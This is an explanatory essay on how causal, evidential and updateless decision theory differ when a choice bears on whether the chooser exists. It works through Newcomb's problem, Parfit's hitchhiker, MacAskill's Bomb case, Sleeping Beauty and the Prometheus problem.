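# Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory when a choice bears on whether the chooser exists

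## Three rules for choosing, and how a choice can bear on whether you exist

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. Its textbook problems concern money, health or the weather, and they take the agent's existence for granted. In a smaller group of problems, existence is also at stake. A creator may have made only the people it predicted would later choose a certain way. A woman may know that her mother once faced the same decision she faces now, and that she was born only because of what her mother chose. A choice may also produce copies or descendants of whoever makes it. Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory are three rules for choosing that often give different answers in these problems, and the differences begin with how each rule uses probabilities.

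### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Under all three rules, an agent maximises expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying therefore comes to 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying to 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study. If she had used the same chance of passing in both sums, having fun would have had the higher total, because it is worth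 more whether she passes or fails, so the probabilities have to vary with the act. Decision theorists disagree about whether they should vary only with what the act causes or with everything the act is evidence for.

Causal and evidential decision theory lead to the same choice for the student, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps her pass. They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

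| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** ranks acts by the outcomes they would cause, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect. In the version by the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out beside a near-equivalent by Brian Skyrms, the formula is

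EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present act. The probability P(K) is the same whichever act A the agent is weighing. In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses, box full and box empty. If the agent's probability for "full" is p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

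**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** ranks acts by how good the expected outcome is, given that the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of the state S conditional on the act A. If the agent believes the predictor is right 95% of the time, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only the one box and gives up the $1,000. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

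People who favour one-boxing point to the record, in which one-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. The other side has a good reply. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal what you should do. Whatever the friend saw, the signal will be to take both, so you may as well follow it without looking. As for the riches of one-boxers, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, and buying the dearer ticket would still not make anyone rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, between bringing about a good result and producing a sign of one. (Ellery Eells argued that an EDT agent who reflects on its own beliefs and desires will find that the act carries no further news about the prediction, and will two-box after all. The standard form of EDT does without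 that refinement.)

### Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in

**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** has the agent choose a policy, which is a plan that says what to do, possibly at random, in each situation the agent could find itself in. The agent judges policies by its prior probabilities, those it has before it learns its situation or even that it exists:

EU(π) = Σ P₀(w | π) × U(w)

The sum is over complete possible histories w, and P₀ is the prior. The agent finds the best policy π, then does what π prescribes for the observations it has made. Decision theorists call such a policy ex ante optimal, meaning best as judged beforehand.

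In the standard Newcomb's problem the agent can find itself in only one situation, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and UDT gives the same 950,000 and 51,000 as EDT. The two theories diverge when both boxes are transparent. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses this variant, which comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. An EDT agent that sees a full box assigns probability 1 to "full" whichever act it chooses, so it takes both boxes, which is worth 1,001,000 rather than 1,000,000. It also takes both if it sees an empty box. A good predictor foresees this, so EDT agents tend to find the box empty. UDT still scores policies by the prior, which makes taking one box whatever one sees worth 950,000 and always taking both worth 51,000. The EDT agent took one box in the standard problem because its choice was evidence about the contents, and seeing the contents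 removes that reason. An agent that learns of its own existence is in much the same position.

UDT began on the discussion site LessWrong, where much of the early work on it appeared. Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* there on 13 August 2009, without the name "updateless", according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai pictured the agent as an algorithm that selects its own output. That choice has consequences wherever the algorithm is run on the same input, including inside a predictor. His first example was "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is accurate, the policy of paying has a prior expected value of half of $0 plus half of $10,100, or $5,050, against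 $100 for refusing. The UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when it can no longer gain anything by paying. CDT and EDT agents keep the $100 because they reason from what they have learnt.

Dai soon found a fault in his first version, which had the agent choose one output at a time. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, you see the result of a coin toss and choose between $10 and $20, but you get nothing if your answer differs from the one you would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that picks its answer separately for each result may choose $10 if it expects that it would have done so after the other result, whereas an agent that picks a whole policy takes $20 whichever way the coin lands. McAllister (2011) writes out both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, and the formula above is essentially the later one, UDT1.1.

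Meacham proposed a nearly identical idea in academic philosophy, called cohesive decision theory. His agent performs the act prescribed by whichever overall strategy scores best by its initial credences, so it does what it would have bound itself to do if it could have. Meacham asks whether "initial" credences are the first ones the agent ever had, which he finds arbitrary, or "ur-priors", the credences it ought to have with no evidence. The difference matters when a choice bears on whether the agent exists. An agent with a first credence already exists and may already be sure that it does, so only ur-priors leave the question open.

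Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit both Dai and Meacham with similar earlier ideas. Their agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. Two systems that give matching outputs because they compute the same function have what they call subjunctive dependence, as when two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on the agent's choice in this way, so an FDT agent one-boxes. FDT differs from UDT mainly in how the agent works out what would follow from an output. UDT, as Dai conceived it, conditions on the output much as EDT conditions on an act. FDT works more like CDT, changing only what depends on the function. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best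 action*, keeps causal probabilities but applies them to policies, and his agent also does not condition on some of what it has observed.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* raises an objection to the whole family. In its example, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but the committed one-boxer gets $1,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Whether it pays to be a one-boxer therefore depends on which demon you are more likely to meet. UDT can handle the case because its formula covers every history in which the policy matters. The drawback is that the right choice in front of one predictor then depends on the prior probability of others the agent may never meet.

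### What updating on "I exist" does

To update on a piece of evidence E is to replace the old probability of each hypothesis H with its probability given E. Apply this to E itself and the new probability is P(E | E), which is 1. Let E be "I exist". Any agent in a position to deliberate has this evidence. Once its probability is 1, conditioning on an act cannot shift it:

P(E | A) = P(E & A) / P(A) = P(A) / P(A) = 1

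This holds for every act A that the agent gives some chance of performing. So an EDT agent cannot count an act as good news about whether it was created, since it already knows that it was. A CDT agent's present acts cannot affect its creation, which lies in the past, and the agent exists in every hypothesis K that still has any probability.

Suppose an agent's life is worth 1,000 to it and never existing is worth 0. Under the prior, an agent with policy X has a 0.9 chance of coming into existence and an agent with policy Y has a 0.1 chance, but following X lowers the value of the agent's life by 10. A UDT agent compares an expected value of 0.9 × 990 = 891 for X with 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for Y, so it follows X. CDT and EDT agents are already certain that they exist, so they compare 990 with 1,000 and follow Y.

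UDT's verdict depends on an assumption about the value of never having existed, which no decision rule supplies and the other two rules don't use here. If that value is also 1,000, as it would be for an agent that counts its own absence as no loss, X comes to 991 and Y to 1,000, so the UDT agent chooses Y too. With these figures, the verdict changes at 988.75, so never existing has to be almost as good as living before the agent switches.

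An EDT or CDT agent has no ordinary ground for avoiding the step by withholding full belief in "I exist", because it is true whenever there is anyone to think it. Certainty does cause trouble for some other self-locating beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a professor who is sure at 11:30 that it is not now noon. Standard updating never lowers a probability of 1, so the professor would still be sure of this at noon. An agent certain that it exists can still be uncertain whether it will survive until tomorrow, whether anyone else exists, and whether it is a flesh-and-blood person or a simulation inside a predictor.

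A second difference between existence and a full box is that nobody can bind themselves to a choice before they exist. A CDT agent that hears of Newcomb's problem before the prediction will bind itself to one-boxing, because doing so causes the predictor to fill the box. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have argued, about other puzzles, that when a rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the fault lies in the missing ability, not in the rule. Meacham rejects this defence, arguing that the agent who cannot bind itself faces a real problem and that some rules handle it well. The defence looks weaker still when the agent's creation is at stake, because no agent could have had the missing ability. But for the same reason, the CDT agent can say that it never had a moment at which following X would have done it any good.

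### Three ways a choice and an existence can be linked

Most choices that involve existence concern future survival, and here the rules normally agree. Suppose an operation costs the equivalent of 1,000 and cuts the risk of death from 10% to 1%, for a patient whose survival is worth 1,000,000. The expected value is 989,000 with the operation and 900,000 without it, whichever formula one uses. The patient is certain of being alive now but not of being alive next year, and the operation causes the chance of being alive next year to rise. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever events correlate with an act only because the act causes them.

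EDT and CDT recommend different acts when an act is a symptom of a danger it does not cause. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the chance of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining. Smoking then has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, so an EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds 1 whatever the chance that it has the gene. An FDT agent also smokes, because the gene does not compute the agent's decision. Predictions can also threaten survival. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made well known, Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks ahead from a reliable forecast of where each person will be. A man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. Under CDT, any reason to think he will go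 to one city is a reason to prefer the other.

A different link holds when a prediction of the choice, or a similar choice by somebody else, has already settled whether the agent exists. Similar choices work much as predictions do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason exactly alike choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The CDT agent defects because it cannot affect the other room, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate. Now suppose the twin is an ancestor whose choice decided whether there would be descendants. The EDT agent cooperated with the twin in the next room because it did not yet know what the twin had done. A descendant knows what the ancestor did because the descendant exists, so under EDT its choice gives no further evidence about its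 own existence. UDT still counts the correlation because it does not update on the fact that the agent exists. UDT most often disagrees with both CDT and EDT in cases of this kind.

A choice can also create more agents, or more occasions for the same agent to choose. CDT and EDT can still take these effects into account after updating, because the new agents or decisions lie in the future and the act can cause them. But if the new agents cannot tell themselves from the original, or if a later decision seems exactly like an earlier one to the agent making it, the agent does not know which agent it is or which decision it faces. It needs probabilities for these possibilities before either theory's formula can give an answer.

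### Not knowing which one you are

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is in a world, rather than about what the world is like. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that some shopper was making a mess. David Lewis imagined a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about their world except which god they are. Both examples are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

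Two rules compete for assigning probabilities in such cases. One is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His definition, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Anthropic Bias*, is that you should reason as though you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself as randomly drawn from. In practice, you keep the prior probability of each world that contains you, then divide it among the places you might occupy in that world. The definition doesn't specify how wide the class should be (all humans, for example, or everyone who has ever wondered about this), and that choice can change the answer.

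Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers, so worlds with more observers gain weight. Dennis Dieks proposed it in 1992 as a rebuttal to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than we think. The term's meaning has since changed, and according to LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption*, what people now call SIA is what Bostrom called SSA and SIA combined. In *Problems and paradoxes in anthropic reasoning*, Bostrom (2013) grants that SIA resolves some of SSA's difficulties, but objects to it with the example of the "presumptuous philosopher", who is almost certain that the cosmology with more observers is true and sees no need for an experiment.

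The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought into the philosophical literature in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

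| Where Beauty might be | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Here each waking counts as an observer. SSA keeps each world's probability at 1/2 because both worlds contain her, and it splits the tails world's half between the two wakings. Heads therefore gets 1/2, the "halfer" answer. SIA doubles the weight of the tails world relative to the heads world because tails has two wakings and heads has one. Heads therefore gets 1/3, the "thirder" answer.

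SSA and SIA reasoners both assign probability 1 to "I exist" whatever they go on to do, so switching between the two assumptions does not undo the step about existence. An SIA reasoner also treats its existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, while an SSA reasoner uses it only to rule out worlds in which it is missing. Switching therefore changes how likely each remaining world is, and can change what CDT and EDT agents choose when copies are involved. A UDT agent needs neither assumption, because it keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and evaluates one policy for all the wakings together. It does need a view on how much the results count when they reach someone else who follows the same policy.

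## Paying the driver who saved your life

An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take the agent to town only if the agent intends to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce payment, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether people mean what they say. The agent decides whether to pay after the rescue, at the cash machine in town. The case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it as an example of a problem in which CDT and EDT agents both do badly.

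Suppose the agent values its life at 1,000,000 and death at 0. Once in town, it ends up with 999,000 if it pays the driver and 1,000,000 if it refuses. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot affect a rescue that has already happened, and an EDT agent refuses because it is already certain that it was rescued. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can sincerely say it will pay. The driver can usually tell, so she leaves such agents in the desert 99 times out of 100.

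A UDT agent compares the two policies by the probabilities that held before the driver made up her mind:

EU(pay) = 0.99 × 999,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 989,010

EU(refuse) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

It pays, and it would do so for any driver who was right more than about 50.03% of the time.

As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would bind itself beforehand if it could, and doing so in the desert would be worth 979,010 to it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. They also argue against EDT from the value of information. An EDT agent that had to decide whether to authorise the payment without knowing whether the driver had rescued it would pay, because paying would be good evidence of a rescue. In the actual problem it will know where it is when it decides, so it would not pay, and it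 loses 979,010 in expectation as a result. An agent that can expect to be worse off for knowing more seems to be reasoning badly.

They also point out that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where most people think it rational to take both. They suspect that people judge the two cases differently because one story emphasizes death in the desert and the other emphasizes the money left behind. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life, which can confound the example. A CDT agent would also pay if refusing would cause it more than $1,000 worth of shame, so the figures above have to include everything the agent cares about.

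### What the driver's judgement depends on

FDT agents pay too, because of subjunctive dependence, the relation that makes two calculators agree on a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish it from causal dependence and coincidence. A scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, so what she writes depends causally on the display. Her calculator and another in Tokyo are both pink, but only by coincidence, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

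In the hitchhiker's case, the function takes "I am safe in town and owe the driver $1,000" as its input and returns "pay" or "refuse". The agent computes it in town, but also in the desert, when it asks itself what it will do later and the driver reads the answer from its face. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) sums up FDT's rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." When an FDT agent imagines a different output, it therefore recalculates everything that depends on the function, including the driver's judgement.

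When an FDT agent in town imagines refusing to pay, it imagines a history in which the driver has probably left it to die, even though it can see the cash machine in front of it. Its totals are 989,010 for paying and 10,000 for refusing, the same as UDT's. The agent uses what it has observed to identify which input the function has received, but not to rule out the histories in which nobody rescued it.

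It is less clear what depends on the agent's function when the predictor is neither a copy of the agent nor a reader of its thoughts. Levinstein and Soares consider a version of the Damascus story in which Death looks up the agent's whereabouts in a reliable appointment book. They still count the entry as dependent on the agent's algorithm, because the algorithm's output, staying in Damascus, is why the book lists that city. They do not count eye colour as dependent on the algorithm. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent would not pay a driver who picked up anyone from a village known for its honesty.

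The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most real prediction is of this cruder sort. His example is a predictor who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. He concludes that FDT agents would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Stuart Armstrong replied in the comments that two-boxing is correct in that example, because your choice has no bearing on your nationality. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) extends the objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* with two predictors, one who tests for a gene and one who runs a simulation. An FDT agent takes both boxes from the first and one box from the second, even though their forecasts always agree.

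MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Whether it is doing the same sums as ours depends on what the sign means to its users. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn (2022) replies that the foreign calculator has to work out our answer before it can flip the sign, so the two share a function whatever the sign means. This reply deals with the calculators but doesn't show how much two people who reason in roughly similar ways have in common.

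FDT also requires an agent to suppose that its decision function returned a different output. A function's output for a given input is fixed, so asking what would follow if mine had returned "refuse" may be asking about a mathematical impossibility. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that in a proof by contradiction mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent needs a more selective way of supposing, and Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of one.

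UDT doesn't need such a theory in the hitchhiker's case, because the driver's accuracy about each policy is part of the story. The researcher Abram Demski makes a similar point in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He says that when a problem can be drawn as a one-player game tree, "best policy by the prior" is well defined without impossible suppositions.

### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She explains in a note that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person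 in the universe, your life is happy, and nobody will ever predict you again. These details remove the ordinary reasons for taking Left, such as keeping up a reputation.

CDT and EDT agents take Right, while an FDT agent takes Left. Let V be what you would lose by burning to death, in dollars, and let e be the error rate, 10⁻²⁴. If your policy is to take Left even when you see a bomb, you will see one only when the predictor has made a mistake, whereas a policy of always taking Right costs you $100 whatever she predicted.

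EU(Left) = −e × V

EU(Right) = −100

Left is better as long as V is less than 100/e, which is 10²⁶, or $100 trillion trillion. Heighn gives the same limit. For someone who values their life at $1,000,000, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. This verdict depends heavily on the error rate. If the predictor were only as accurate as the hitchhiker's driver, the limit would be $10,000, and the same person would take Right. They should take Left only if the predictor errs less than once in 10,000 cases.

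The calculation assumes that the simulated you also saw a bomb. MacAskill doesn't say whether it did, and Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that the answer depends on this. If the simulation saw an empty box, the predictor was forecasting what you do when there is no bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. UDT agents and MacAskill agree on this, so his objection requires that the simulation saw a bomb.

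MacAskill bases this on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. In front of the open boxes, you know everything relevant, including that taking Right will cost you $100 and taking Left will kill you. MacAskill considers the objection that nobody should be certain of anything empirical. He answers that you are certain of whatever belongs to your evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would support his argument equally well. He accepts the spirit of Yudkowsky and Soares's test, which judges a decision theory by the utility an agent achieves, and says that FDT fails it here more badly than CDT or EDT fails it anywhere.

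The most common reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver, since nothing is uncertain once the hitchhiker is in town and 1,000,000 is more than 999,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already given up the principle, and Heighn concludes that taking Left is exactly as rational as paying. The reply is right about the principle, but Heighn's conclusion overlooks a difference between the two agents. The driver rescued the payer because she predicted its choice correctly, and the fare pays for a life it now has. If the Left-taker sees a bomb, the predictor got its choice wrong, and its policy has brought it nothing and is about to kill it. You could consistently pay the driver and take Right, as long as you accept that you will then almost always find a bomb and lose $100.

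Demski's defence is that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. Anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and the process MacAskill describes almost never puts a Left-taker in front of a bomb. Demski likens the objection that you are now in front of one to regretting an excellent bet because it lost. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares it to mocking people for boarding a plane that crashed. Both comparisons show that a terrible outcome doesn't discredit a good policy. They help less with the choice itself, because you can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't take back the stake and the passengers can't get off the plane.

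MacAskill argues against relying on the prior at all. Suppose you expected, under your prior, to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that you would order the avocado if you relied on the prior. Demski replies, more convincingly, that "order whichever you turn out to like" is itself a policy, and that it is better than always ordering avocado when judged by the prior. A UDT agent therefore uses what it learns. Its choices differ from an updating agent's only when what it would do in one situation affects what happens in another, as with the driver and the predictor.

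Another commenter suspects that Bomb is persuasive because we reason badly about tiny probabilities. Most people would not press a button that paid $100 and carried the same chance of burning to death, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, compared with $100 for Right. The rare agent who sees the fine must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Taking Left looks much less mad in this version, though it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

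### Who gains from the policy and who pays for it

The difference between the payer and the Left-taker is close to one that Demski (2018) draws in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. Demski calls a problem "all-upside" if you do better by reasoning updatelessly in the situation you are in, and "mixed-upside" if the gain goes to versions of you in situations you know did not happen. His example of a mixed-upside problem is counterfactual mugging, in which the agent pays $100 on heads because the predictor would have given it $10,000 on tails.

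A commenter suggested another distinction, which Demski accepted. Some policies make you worse off only in a situation that the policy itself makes impossible. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, both results of the coin toss remain possible whatever your policy is, and you give something up in one to benefit in the other.

We can sort the cases by holding fixed whatever your policy cannot influence, such as a coin toss or whether the predictor errs on this occasion, and comparing the policies row by row.

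| Case | What chance settles | UDT's policy | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker (pay or refuse) | Driver judges correctly | 999,000 | 0 |
| | Driver errs | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Bomb (Left or Right) | Predictor is correct | 0 | −100 |
| | Predictor errs | −V | −100 |
| Counterfactual mugging (pay or refuse), perfect predictor | Heads | −100 | 0 |
| | Tails | 10,000 | 0 |

If the driver in the hitchhiker's case and the predictor in Bomb never err, neither paying nor taking Left has a downside. Paying gives 999,000 where refusing gives 0, and a Left-taker never sees a bomb, so its willingness to burn does it no harm. If they can err, both policies harm some agents, but at different points. A payer loses out only when the driver misjudges it, and it then dies in the desert without ever having to decide whether to pay. Every agent that actually hands over $1,000 is better off for being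 disposed to do so. In Bomb, a Left-taker sees a bomb only when the predictor has misjudged it, and following its policy then kills it. That may be why people who would happily pay the driver balk at taking Left.

Counterfactual mugging is mixed even with a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and we count only gains and losses, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 4,900, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50. Vaniver describes a similar but more everyday case. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1, but you can collect only if she predicts that you would pay up after losing. People who would pay gain 50 cents a bet on average, while people who wouldn't pay gain nothing.

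The agent's prior hardly matters in an all-upside case, because the policy wins in every row, but it can decide the answer in a mixed case. If the agent's prior probability of tails is q, it should pay the perfect mugger only when 10,000q is more than 100(1 − q), that is, when q is above 1/101. Demski therefore calls the claim of a higher expected value "quite subjective" in mixed cases, and suggests firm guarantees for all-upside cases and a compromise for mixed ones.

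The trouble is worst when the mugger uses an arithmetical fact instead of a coin. Suppose he would have paid you if some very large number had been prime. You could have worked out whether it was, so how much arithmetic should your prior include? If it includes too little, you would pay a mugger who promised you riches if the second prime number was 4.

One reader of the post thought that the distinction would be pointless for agents that can rewrite themselves. By ordinary expected utility, an agent that expects a mugging tomorrow should rewrite itself today so that it will pay, and so the reader argued that no theory short of full updatelessness would survive for long. This is a good argument when the coin hasn't been tossed yet, but it doesn't give an agent that has already seen heads and never rewrote itself a reason to pay.

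### Commitments and acts

Critics of updateless rules mostly grant that the policies are good to have, but deny that this settles what to do. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who wants $1, once, to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz objects that the blackmailer has already come: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

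MacAskill borrows from ethics the distinction between what makes an act right and the procedure people should use to decide. A utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises out of habit than by calculating each time. Similarly, he thinks, a causal decision theorist can evaluate characters as well as acts. It can be right to be someone who pays drivers even if it is wrong to pay once you are in town. On this view, FDT is a theory about procedures and does not compete with CDT and EDT. Bentham's Bulldog agrees, writing in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023) that decision theory is about which choice is rational, and that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average.

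These two judgments don't contradict each other, but no agent can satisfy both. An agent that reliably pays acts wrongly by CDT's standard every time it reaches town, but if it would refuse to pay, as CDT requires, the driver usually leaves it to die. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they think a theory of rational choice should endorse its own use, whereas a CDT agent, given the chance, would stop using CDT for future problems and keep it for those already under way. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that result and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, says that distinguishing carefully between levels only clarifies the argument that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts.

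Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride refuses the blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Heighn objects that this replaces the problem with an easier one, like improving a chess program by counting its opening position as a win. Schwarz's proposal is a sensible way to build an agent that does well, but it leaves open what an agent without pride or affection should do.

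Philosophers have discussed a more general form of the question under the name "resoluteness", which means sticking to a plan against your present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some rely on claims about when it is rational not to reconsider a plan, and others on the idea that if a way of deliberating is valuable, it is rational to act as it directs.

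Elias Schmied's July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a compromise. It lets the academic theories keep the word "rational" and treats updatelessness as a separate subject, the study of what it would have been good to commit to. The agent makes one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have bound itself to do, so it pays the driver while granting that paying is irrational. Schmied claims that this approach recommends the same acts as FDT without any need to talk about altering the past. He offers the idea mainly as an introduction to the debate, and in a separate discussion he says he prefers an updateless form of EDT.

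In reply to Schmied's post, Wei Dai wrote that before conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational, we should rule out a more elegant account on which we simply do what is rational at all times. Other readers asked what someone who has made the great commitment should do if the bomb is really there. One thought they should obviously take Right. Another, who supports FDT, said that its defenders need to answer this question. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 essay raised a different difficulty. If you can decide to follow FDT before anyone predicts you, that decision binds you causally, and it is unclear why a thought experiment should allow this way of binding yourself and exclude the others. A CDT agent would also bind itself this way if it could.

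UDT's formula yields an act for each situation, so the claim that updateless rules say only what to commit to is false if taken literally. For the hitchhiker in town, the act is to pay, whether or not the agent ever promised itself anything. But the critics are right that the act's score is that of a whole policy, calculated with probabilities the agent no longer holds. This is easy to accept with a perfect driver, since in no possible history does anyone reach town and keep the $1,000. In front of a real bomb, or after the coin has landed heads, an agent that cares only about what happens to it from now on has nothing to gain by following UDT. To persuade that agent, a UDT advocate needs the further premise that an act is rational if it belongs to the best policy. The CDT advocate also relies on a premise, that an act is rational if its effects from now on are best, and the expected values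 don't favour either premise over the other.

Schmied's truce also depends on the agent having had a chance to commit itself. The hitchhiker had that chance in the desert. But if a creator makes only people it predicts will act a certain way, an agent it creates never had such a chance, so any argument for following UDT there has to be about the act itself.

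## A creator who made only people predicted to refuse money

Omega, a wise and trustworthy being, shows you two boxes that hold $100 each. You may take both boxes or only Box B. You keep whatever you take, and your choice has no other consequences. Before you choose, Omega tells you that a god called Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos. If he predicted that an embryo would grow into a person who would take only Box B in this situation, he created it and implanted it in a woman. If he predicted that the person would take both, he filed the blueprint away. His predictions were very good, though not perfect, and you are one of the people he made.

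This is the Prometheus problem, from *You're in Newcomb's Box*, which HonoreDB posted on LessWrong in 2011 to lead up to an argument about evolution. It resembles the hitchhiker's case, with birth in place of rescue, except that people can't resolve to do anything before they exist.

### What the three rules recommend

Let L be the dollar value an agent places on its life, leaving out the boxes. A CDT agent compares L + 200 for taking both boxes with L + 100 for taking one, and takes both, because nothing it does now can affect its creation. An EDT agent makes the same comparison because it is certain that it exists. If it takes both boxes, it learns that Prometheus misjudged it, but this doesn't reduce its payoff.

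Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the EDT hitchhiker loses by knowing too much is harder to make here, because anyone choosing between the boxes must already know that they themselves exist, unless they might be a simulation that Prometheus is running to make his guess.

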